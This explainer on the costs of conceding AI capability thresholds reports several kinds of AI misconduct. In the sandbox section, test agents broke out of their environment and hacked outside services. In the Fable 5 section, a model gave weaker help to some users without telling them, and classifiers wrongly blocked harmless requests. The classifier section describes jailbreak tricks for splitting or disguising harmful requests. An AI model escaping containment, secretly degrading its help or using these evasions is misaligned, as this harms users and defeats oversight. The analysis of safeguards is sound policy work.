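# What conceding a dangerous capability threshold costs an AI developer

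## What a capability threshold is and what happens when a developer concedes one

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, at which an AI developer has to apply stronger safeguards to a model. The capability might be helping someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computer networks without human direction. Most thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the policies developers publish to link levels of capability to safeguards. A developer concedes a threshold when it declares that a model has reached it, or that it will treat the model as if it had. The safeguards that follow cost money and can delay a release or drive away customers. The developer usually decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, so anyone judging a claim that a model falls short needs some idea of what the developer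 would have lost by conceding.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind followed within months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and introduced the idea, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of which set capability thresholds. The threats they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. Two developers, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Most of the others rely more on verbal descriptions, which Microsoft defends by arguing that the science of risk assessment is young and needs flexibility. Verbal descriptions also give a developer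 more room to argue about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### From threat to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, addresses the threat of a terrorist group or other non-state actor using a known biological agent as a weapon. A model reaches the capability threshold, which OpenAI labels High, when it gives "novices", people with a basic technical background, meaningful help in creating such a threat. OpenAI measures that help against what the same people could have done with the tools available in 2021.

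OpenAI then evaluates the model in two ways. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. "Deep dives" are slower and include probing by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations, to check whether the automated scores mean what they appear to mean. OpenAI runs the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals would hide what the model can do. It uses the results to decide whether the model has reached the threshold, and that decision determines the safeguards. For a model at High in biology, OpenAI must have protections against misuse before external release and must meet a list of security requirements.

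OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgment on all the evidence, including how far to trust the tests. A model could therefore pass the indicative score and still be found below the threshold after a deep dive. But under the framework, OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its capabilities. The people who make the finding decide how much weight to give each consideration.

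### Two ladders

Until February 2026, when it restructured its policy, Anthropic used a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It modelled them on laboratory biosafety levels, as it explained in *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, with ASL-1 for very basic systems such as chess programs. An ASL is a set of safeguards, and a separate list of capability thresholds determines which set a model needs. Every Claude model before May 2025 ran under ASL-2. One threshold for ASL-3, called CBRN-3, concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially strengthen the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The safeguards for that level remained mostly unwritten. Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined,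 hoping to fill them in once it understood such models better.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each threat, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new way to cause such harm, one with no ready precedent. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

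| Level | Example of a capability that triggers it | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 (Anthropic) | None; this was the baseline | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests; guard its weights against opportunistic theft |
| ASL-3 (Anthropic) | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons | Make the model robust to persistent misuse; guard its weights against sophisticated non-state attackers |
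| ASL-4 and above (Anthropic) | Substantially strengthening a state's weapons programme | Largely undefined |
| High (OpenAI) | Meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats | Safeguards against misuse before external release; security controls during development |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

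The weights mentioned in the table are a model's learned parameters. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's protections, so both companies limit access to the weights as well as use of the model.

The duties attached to a capability level depend on the threat. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only the security controls. One that reaches High in cybersecurity needs those controls, safeguards against misuse on external release, and further safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. Any estimate of the burden of a High finding therefore has to specify the threat.

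### Below, reached and "cannot rule out"

Developers have issued three kinds of finding about capability thresholds, although frameworks read as though a model either has or has not reached one. In a below-threshold finding, the developer concludes that the model has not reached the threshold. In a plain concession, the developer concludes that it has. In a precautionary concession, the developer says it cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold, and applies the stronger safeguards on that basis.

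Anthropic and OpenAI wrote different rules for cases where it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to stay under ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so unresolved doubt counted in favour of stronger protection. OpenAI's framework lets its internal reviewers find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or order a deep dive. OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross, but no rule requires it to treat doubt as a crossing. The same uncertain evidence could therefore require Anthropic to concede a threshold while leaving OpenAI free to decide.

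Anthropic made the first of the two best-known precautionary concessions in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2, but had improved on tests that stand in for steps in building a biological weapon. After that launch, Anthropic decided to put ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary, because it wanted them ready before it needed them and expected the early versions to need fixing. Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the weapons-related tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had seen. Anthropic said that it could not rule out the need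 for ASL-3 and was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic described applying the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 as proactive, which seems fair as a description of the engineering. But the company had less choice on launch day than the word suggests, because by its own account its policy required the higher standard for any model it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic left open the possibility of removing the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

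OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using a web browser and other tools. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and that a series of steps that each look minor can together take a model over the threshold.

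The test results behind that decision were mixed:

- On questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored higher than OpenAI's earlier models but stayed below the median expert's 42%.
- On a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, every model beat the score of an expert at the 80th percentile (63%), and none matched the experts' consensus score of 80%.
- SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very hard questions that turn on searching the literature and that OpenAI's earlier model o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four, against an average of 1.5 for o3. On fifteen hard virology questions it failed, as o3 had.
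- Seven outside experts who each spent three to five hours with the model saw large benefits for graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

A reader who wanted a below-threshold finding could have built one from these results, and so could a reader who wanted a concession.

Both developers also made below-threshold findings alongside their concessions. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, a determination its policy required before any release under ASL-3, and it placed the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 below the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI found ChatGPT agent below High in cybersecurity, where it performed about as well as o3 and, like the other models tested, could not complete a simulated network attack unless the testers supplied part of the solution. More recent findings are also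 mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that both of those models reach Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, while only Astra reaches High in AI self-improvement. An auditor will therefore rarely face a company that concedes every threshold or none, and the finding that needs examining is often a below-threshold one in the same document as a concession.

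### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic later described biology as a "zone of ambiguity", a term for the situation both companies had faced in 2025. It said preset capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either, because making a weapon takes more than knowing the right answers. Anthropic also supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

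The cost of conceding has the most room to influence a finding when a model falls in this zone. If a model fails every quick test, a below-threshold finding is easy to defend and the cost of conceding hardly affects it. If a model plainly does what the threshold describes, denial becomes hard to sustain. Between those points the evidence supports either answer, and two teams acting in good faith could reach different conclusions. A precautionary concession is also less effective at changing what others do. Anthropic observed that its own uncertainty gave it a weak case when it urged other companies and governments to act, so a developer that concedes in the zone may well be the only one to take on the burden.

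A developer can move quickly from being unable to rule out a capability to concluding that a model has it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold.

### Who makes the finding

OpenAI staff submit the test results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee then makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy and what remaining risk to accept. Under OpenAI's published rules, the same leadership appoints the panel's members and chair, funds and staffs the safeguards, and can decide without the panel. A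 committee of the board of directors oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI chooses when to invite outside experts and treats their opinions as one input among several.

Anthropic likewise made the Opus 4 finding itself, with evidence from external testers, some of it apparently influential. At OpenAI, the person who makes the final decision is also responsible for the revenue that a concession puts at risk, and the board that provides the independent check will usually see the evidence after management has framed it. None of this shows that either company has let cost sway a finding.

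### Which costs belong to the concession

A developer that concedes will point to everything it spends on safeguards. Much of that spending may have nothing to do with the concession. The useful quantity is the attributable cost, meaning the cost that the concession causes:

attributable cost = (spending and lost income if the developer concedes) − (spending and lost income if it makes a below-threshold finding)

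A hypothetical company already spends $10 million a year on a misuse classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. It would keep the classifier whatever it found about its model's capabilities, for the sake of its reputation and its business customers. If the company concedes the threshold and leaves the classifier unchanged, the attributable cost is zero, even though its framework now requires the classifier. If the concession forces it to spend another $3 million to widen the classifier's coverage, the attributable cost is $3 million.

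OpenAI provided a real example in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI required a new monitoring system for certain training runs and tests of every model above a given level of general capability. It then extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools because of the Critical finding, so only the extension resulted from conceding the threshold.

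The cost of conceding a threshold depends partly on timing. Anthropic decided to build the ASL-3 protections before it had made any finding about Opus 4, so by launch it had probably spent most of the building cost, and no finding could recover it. A finding could still affect the cost of running the protections, because Anthropic had reserved the right to switch them off. Both costs count when explaining why a company did or did not prepare for a threshold a year earlier. Later concessions tend to be cheaper because developers can reuse safeguards built for the first model to reach a threshold. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one deployment to the next and thinks that most launches may need few new ones.

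A developer that concedes a threshold may have to run classifiers, which use computing power and sometimes annoy paying users by blocking legitimate requests. It may also have to delay a release or limit it to vetted customers, and at OpenAI's highest capability level it may have to stop development. Protecting the model's weights takes staff and equipment and slows down researchers. The developer's own finding can trigger legal duties to report, document or submit to outside review. Meanwhile, rivals that haven't conceded a threshold can sell less restricted products. Customers, investors and governments also react to the announcement, and some may view the developer more favourably because of it.

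## Pricing misuse classifiers and wrongful refusals

A developer that concedes a threshold for biological weapons or hacking usually has to run a misuse classifier, which uses computing power and can delay answers. Engineers from different teams have to build the classifier into the company's products and keep it working as those products change. If other companies sell access to the model on their own platforms, the developer has to make sure the classifier runs there too. Customers whose legitimate requests the classifier blocks complain, ask for exemptions or take their work elsewhere. Developers have published far more about the computing cost than about the other burdens, although it is now probably one of the smallest.

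### How the classifiers work

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but people get past that training with prompts called jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added two more checks to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An input classifier examines the user's prompt and can block it before the model answers. An output classifier estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word) the model produces, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate passes a preset level, the answer stops.

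Both classifiers are language models themselves. Researchers at Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that lists forbidden topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted ones, such as school chemistry. They used a model without the usual refusals to generate example requests and answers for each topic, then trained the classifiers on them. Claude alone blocked 14% of a set of jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons information, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95%.

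Later testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful question in harmless-looking pieces through a long prompt, or have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate checks with an "exchange" classifier that examines the answer together with the prompt. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing than the two it replaced.

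The team recovered that extra compute, and much more, by putting a lighter check in front of the full classifier. This check is a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces internally while it writes, so it takes almost no compute to run. The probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier. For that share, a weighted average of the two scores determines whether to block.

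### The computing bill

Anthropic's headline figures for the two systems come from different kinds of measurement.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Basis | Estimate from Anthropic's list prices and the average length of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges | Anthropic's estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4 |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% of requests |
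| Basis | Random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in a "shadow" trial that scored requests without blocking them |

The prompts in the 2025 sample averaged about 19,300 tokens and the answers about 600, so almost all of the 23.7% came from running long prompts through a second model. The probe now mostly avoids that step. The 1% figure comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, and applies to a large, expensive model. The same classifier would probably add a bigger percentage to the cost of a small one. Cunningham and colleagues give only relative figures in the paper. They report that the new system needs 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation did, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, which is close to the announced 1%. For a developer that spends $100 million a year running a model, classifier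 costs would have fallen from about $24 million to about $1 million.

The 0.38-point increase in refusals amounts to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it applies to a classifier for chemical weapons alone. When the same researchers used similar methods with a constitution for the wider CBRN category, the system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the redesign achieved, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their version of the previous generation already refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two of their intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

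A developer also largely chooses its refusal rate. An early classifier prototype that Sharma and colleagues tuned for robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For the later version, they first fixed limits on how many harmless requests the system could block, then looked for the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. A company that blames its classifiers for too many refusals should be able to explain why it picked that setting and how much protection it would have lost with a looser one.

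Anthropic's view of the burden shifted within a year. In January 2025, its researchers described a 23.7% compute overhead and a 0.38-point rise in refusals as compatible with practical deployment. In January 2026, when presenting a more efficient system, they wrote that the same overhead and refusals had made the first system less viable to deploy. Both descriptions may be sincere, but an auditor should rely on the measurements instead and check which generation of classifier they come from.

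### Staff, delay and exemptions

Neither company has published what the engineering costs. The 2025 paper has about forty authors and the 2026 paper has 29, though many of them must have worked on other things as well. Testing costs much less. Anthropic paid a total of $95,000 to the outsiders who tried to break its prototype. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports 3,526 hours of expert testing for the company's cybersecurity safeguards, which would cost about $1 million at a hypothetical $300 an hour.

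The larger expense is probably the work that continues after launch. Staff have to update the classifiers when the serving software changes, answer customers whose requests are blocked, and decide which customers to exempt. They also have to negotiate with the cloud companies that resell the model, since an attacker needs only one platform without the classifiers. This work falls to people in several departments who have other priorities, so it slows their other projects and may never appear in a safety budget.

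Conceding a threshold does not account for all of these costs. Sharma and colleagues state that they did their research to meet Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so Anthropic incurred the cost of inventing the classifiers because of the policy, not because of the later finding about Claude Opus 4.

Delay is harder to price because it varies so much between requests. Output classifiers that score tokens as they appear add little waiting time for most users. But OpenAI holds some requests about cybersecurity or biology for further checks, and tells affected users on its help pages that they can retry with a faster model that may handle complex requests less well.

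### Why a low average can hide a large loss

Most people never ask a chatbot about toxins or software exploits, so the average refusal rate understates how often chatbots refuse people whose work is close to forbidden topics. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifiers on 1,000 real conversations about chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of them, on top of the 3.6% that the model had already refused. That increase in refusals is about nine times the increase across all traffic.

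The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers attributed the gap to the classifiers' limited grasp of advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. A professional chemist's questions look more like GPQA than like the average conversation, though exam questions differ from real customer requests and the 2026 system may do better.

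A hypothetical example shows how much an average of 0.05% can conceal. Suppose that 1% of a developer's requests come from biologists and that the classifier blocks 4% of them, while it blocks only 0.01% of everyone else's:

(1% × 4%) + (99% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.05%

The developer can truthfully report that it blocks one request in two thousand while blocking two of the fifty requests a biologist sends each day.

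Security researchers have a further problem, because their ordinary work may be what the classifier is designed to detect. OpenAI restricts "high risk dual-use" activity in GPT-5.3-Codex, which includes finding software vulnerabilities and scanning networks on a large scale. Companies pay penetration testers to do both. OpenAI's remedy is trusted access, which requires users to verify their identity. It warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that security professionals might be affected while it calibrated the classifiers.

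The average rate also understates how often wrongful blocks interrupt agents. If an agent takes 200 steps and each step has an independent 0.05% chance of a wrongful block, almost one task in ten will be blocked. The real share would be lower because flags tend to cluster in the same tasks, but a customer who loses an overnight run will care more about that loss than about the low rate per step.

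### Most blocked requests can be legitimate

If malicious requests are rare enough, even an accurate classifier will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier blocks 95% of malicious requests and 0.05% of legitimate ones. It will block 95 malicious requests and about 500 of the 999,900 legitimate ones, so about 84% of the blocked requests will be legitimate.

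In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the classifier blocks, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it blocks:

legitimate share of blocks = *f*(1 − *p*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]

The result depends heavily on *p*, which no developer knows precisely.

| Malicious requests per million | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Malicious requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of blocks |
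|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | about 10 | 500 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 95 | 500 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 95 | 3,800 | 98% |

A high legitimate share is therefore weak evidence that a classifier works badly. The number of legitimate requests blocked matters more for pricing, and it barely changes across the first three rows.

OpenAI has published figures for the monitor that makes the closer judgment on GPT-5.3-Codex. Its flags were correct 37.1% of the time on users' prompts and 24.1% of the time on the model's answers. It caught 77.8% of the prompts and 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged. OpenAI had filled this test with borderline cases and past failures, so the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic. OpenAI said it had deliberately accepted more false alarms to catch more dangerous requests, and that its safeguards would sometimes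 block low-risk use. The figures may understate the loss to legitimate users, because when the monitor flags a penetration tester's request for a working exploit, OpenAI counts the flag as correct even though the customer has lost a legitimate request.

### Fallback routing

Instead of blocking a request, a developer can route it to a weaker model. If the customer finds the weaker answer worth 70% as much, this fallback cuts the loss on that request from 100% to 30%. The saving shrinks when the developer applies fallback to many more requests than it would have refused, or when customers find out afterwards that they paid for one model and got another.

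OpenAI ran into both problems with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex. When it released the model in February 2026, it conceded the cybersecurity threshold as a precaution for the first time. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower monitor compares that content with a list of threats. OpenAI sends some of the high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. Vaughan (2026), a developer, explains in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that repeated flags can send all of a user's requests there until the user verifies their identity or the restriction ends.

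Within a week of the release, a paying subscriber noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, then found in the program's logs that GPT-5.2 was answering (*Ask HN*, 2026, a post on the forum Hacker News). A bug in OpenAI's flagging appears to have caused at least some of the early switches. OpenAI did not yet notify customers of the switch, but promised to do so in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its own forum. Another customer objected there that even organisations with verified identities could lose access.

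False flags continued after the notices were fixed. Vaughan collected reports of Codex rerouting people who were writing login code, handling browser cookies or testing their own software. In April one user triggered a flag while tidying up a program's visual interface, which involved no security work. In July, according to a later post by Vaughan (2026), false positives led to an emergency rollback of a Codex release within four days. These reports cannot establish a false positive rate, because people don't file reports when the classifier works. They do show that false alarms affect ordinary programmers, a much larger group of customers than security researchers.

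Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It had previously limited models of that class to vetted partners because of their capabilities. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 or were refused.

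The complaints began at once. One customer reported that a message containing only the word "hello" was blocked, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Another could not get help editing a résumé for a security job, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the word "cancer" triggered the biology safeguard. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as the technology news site Silicon Canals reported. Several independent testing organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. That is itself a commercial cost for a company selling the most capable model on the market.

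Anthropic deliberately made the biology classifier very broad. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that precise classifiers take time to tune, and that a broad one let customers use the model in the meantime. By this account, Anthropic accepted the wrongful refusals in order to release the model earlier. An estimate of their cost should therefore be weighed against the income Anthropic would have lost by waiting, and the total should not include both a full delay and a full set of launch-day refusals.

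The problem also shrank quickly. By September, Anthropic listed biology among the categories in which its classifiers raised the fewest false alarms. It gave that as a reason to charge customers for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model produces any output, and it said that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Requests blocked that early are free in most other categories, including cybersecurity. A customer with a legitimate biology question can therefore be charged for a refusal, which shifts a little of the cost from the developer to the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out similar rules for two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

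Some of the anger over Fable 5 arose because Anthropic had also set the model to give weaker help to people developing frontier language models, without telling them. This restriction had little to do with biology or hacking. Anthropic's terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models, as the company noted in a passage that appears in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded that it switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. The company also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Safeguards that protect a company from competitors, including distillation blocks, would make sense whatever it found about biological weapons. Losses from these safeguards should therefore not be counted as a result of conceding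 that threshold, even when customers complain about all the restrictions together.

### Interrupted tasks on Astra

OpenAI gave the broadest warning so far when it announced its Critical finding on Astra. It said the model's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no apparent connection to security. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model through OpenAI's API, the task stops, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported.

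Interruptions are probably more disruptive for API customers than for people at a keyboard, who can click to continue. An automated process that stops when no one is watching may leave work half done, and the customer has to write software to detect the stop and restart the process. OpenAI published no estimate of how often this would happen, but it said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

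Two kinds of safeguard cause these interruptions. Misuse classifiers look for people using Astra to attack others. A misalignment monitor looks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself, so it can halt tasks unrelated to hacking. OpenAI extended that monitoring because of the Critical finding, so the resulting interruptions are largely due to the concession. Not every cybersecurity block on Astra can be attributed to the concession, because OpenAI already ran misuse classifiers on earlier models that it treated as High.

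### From complaints to lost customers

Bug reports and forum posts about Codex and Fable 5 show that wrongful refusals annoyed paying customers, some of them influential. But counts of cancelled subscriptions are hard to find, and complaints are a poor measure of how many customers left. Some of the people who complained loudest may have stayed because the restricted model was still the best available, while others may have moved their work without complaining.

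The developer can make a much better estimate from its own records:

lost income = affected paying customers × extra share who leave because of blocks × yearly income from each

Suppose 20,000 specialists each pay $200 a month and wrongful refusals drive away 5% of them. The developer loses 1,000 customers and $2.4 million a year, more than twice the $1 million computing bill in the earlier example. If the specialists are instead large laboratories and security firms with contracts of $500,000 each, losing ten costs $5 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a reviewer who looks only at computing could miss most of the cost.

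The share of customers who leave because of blocks is the hardest input to estimate. A company could compare cancellation rates between customers who were wrongly blocked and customers who were not, preferably matched by profession and usage. It could also break down refusal rates by type of customer and count the exemption requests it receives. A developer with none of these figures is guessing when it argues that classifiers would ruin a product.

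## Pricing restricted and delayed release

Classifiers don't catch every attack, so a developer that concedes a threshold may also limit who can use the model, or hold it back until stronger safeguards are ready. Either choice can cost far more than running the classifiers. The loss depends mostly on how long customers have to wait and how many still buy the model afterwards.

### Five release options

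A developer has roughly five options, listed here from the one that usually costs least to the one that usually costs most.

| Option | Income lost | Income only postponed | Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release with safeguards | Sales lost to wrongful refusals | Little, if the safeguards are ready | None |
| Dangerous functions for vetted users only | Legitimate users who fail the checks or never apply | Sales to users waiting for approval | Quick checks on many applicants |
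| Release to selected organisations only | Everyday use by all other customers during the restriction | Long contracts signed once general sales begin | Thorough checks on a few partners |
| Internal use only | All sales, if the model never goes on the market | Some sales, if the developer releases it later | Controls on staff access |
| No further development | All sales, plus the model's help in building later ones | Whatever the project can still earn if it resumes | None |

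Delaying a release postpones income if customers later buy what they would have bought earlier, and loses it if they don't. A bank that signs a two-year contract in November instead of September has postponed its payments. A programmer who would have spent $300 on the model in September won't spend an extra $300 in November to make up for it, so the developer has lost that income. In both cases, only the additional income from the new model counts toward the cost of the delay, because most customers keep paying for the old one while they wait.

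Under trusted access, everyone can buy an ordinary version of the model, and vetted customers also get the dangerous functions. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra this way. At launch, the ordinary version helped with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws but blocked the creation of exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Buyers of the blocked functions may have few alternatives, because Anthropic and Google also keep their most cyber-capable configurations behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. More of the income from these functions is therefore probably delayed rather than lost.

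OpenAI has not published what vetting costs. A rough estimate would be:

vetting cost = (applicants × cost of each check) + (profit from legitimate customers who give up or fail)

Suppose 10,000 people apply and a basic identity check costs $50 each, for a total of $500,000. Another 500 applicants are organisations that want the strongest tools, and reviewing each one's business and security costs $4,000, which adds $2 million. If 1,000 legitimate applicants give up, and each would have brought in $2,400 a year, the developer also loses $2.4 million a year. In this invented example, one year of lost revenue is about equal to the cost of all the checks. The developer also has to watch for shared or stolen accounts among vetted customers.

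A developer that releases a model only to selected organisations has fewer checks to do, though each takes longer. Everyone else goes without the model, and the developer's main cost is the income it would have earned from them. The selected organisations may pay enough to replace some of that income, or the developer may let them use the model for free in return for testing.

A model that is never sold can still write code and help build its successors, but the safeguards required at OpenAI's Critical level make internal use slower and more expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encrypted copies of the model, monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a task, and a period of restricted use before wider release inside the company as a coding agent. During such a period, some engineers have to work with a weaker model. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added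 roughly 20% to the computing it covered, with large differences between tasks. At that rate, monitoring a hypothetical $50 million of computing would add $10 million.

A company that stops developing a model gives up all future income from it. The cost of stopping also includes idle computers, but not money already spent on training. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At an assumed $2 an hour each, leaving that many idle for two weeks would waste about $67 million. A company that could move other work onto them would waste much less.

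The order of the restrictions in the table can change depending on how long each one lasts. If a model would earn the same amount every day for 270 days, withholding the whole model for 27 days costs 10% of that income. Permanently withholding functions that bring in 15% of the income costs more, although it looks like a milder restriction.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

Astra was the first model for which OpenAI conceded its highest threshold. The main steps took less than a month:

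- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. According to OpenAI, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. It gave no release date, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) observed that the pause could delay any release.
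- **18 August:** OpenAI published a longer account of the slowdown. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, was on hold. Many Astra tasks were also waiting to move to more secure systems. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.
- **1 September:** OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. It also judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
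- **3 September:** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its trusted access programme. Paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cybersecurity functions at first, with other vetted users to be added later.

OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same API prices Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). The restrictions evidently did not force OpenAI to undercut its main competitor. The cyber functions reached the market later, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a product for cybersecurity work, on 5 November (OpenAI, *Safety* news page), nine weeks after the main release.

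### What OpenAI paused, and why

Many reports described a two-week pause in training, most of which seems to have been a response to security incidents rather than to the Critical finding. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Astra was not involved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, counted at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks. The company therefore had an urgent reason to secure its research systems whatever it found about Astra.

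| What OpenAI paused | For how long | Did the Critical finding cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet | From just after the July incident; restored task by task | No |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | Two weeks | Mostly not; OpenAI later linked it to the July incident |
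| Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | From 7 August; much of it was still paused on 18 August | Largely |
| The largest reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Partly |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Unclear |

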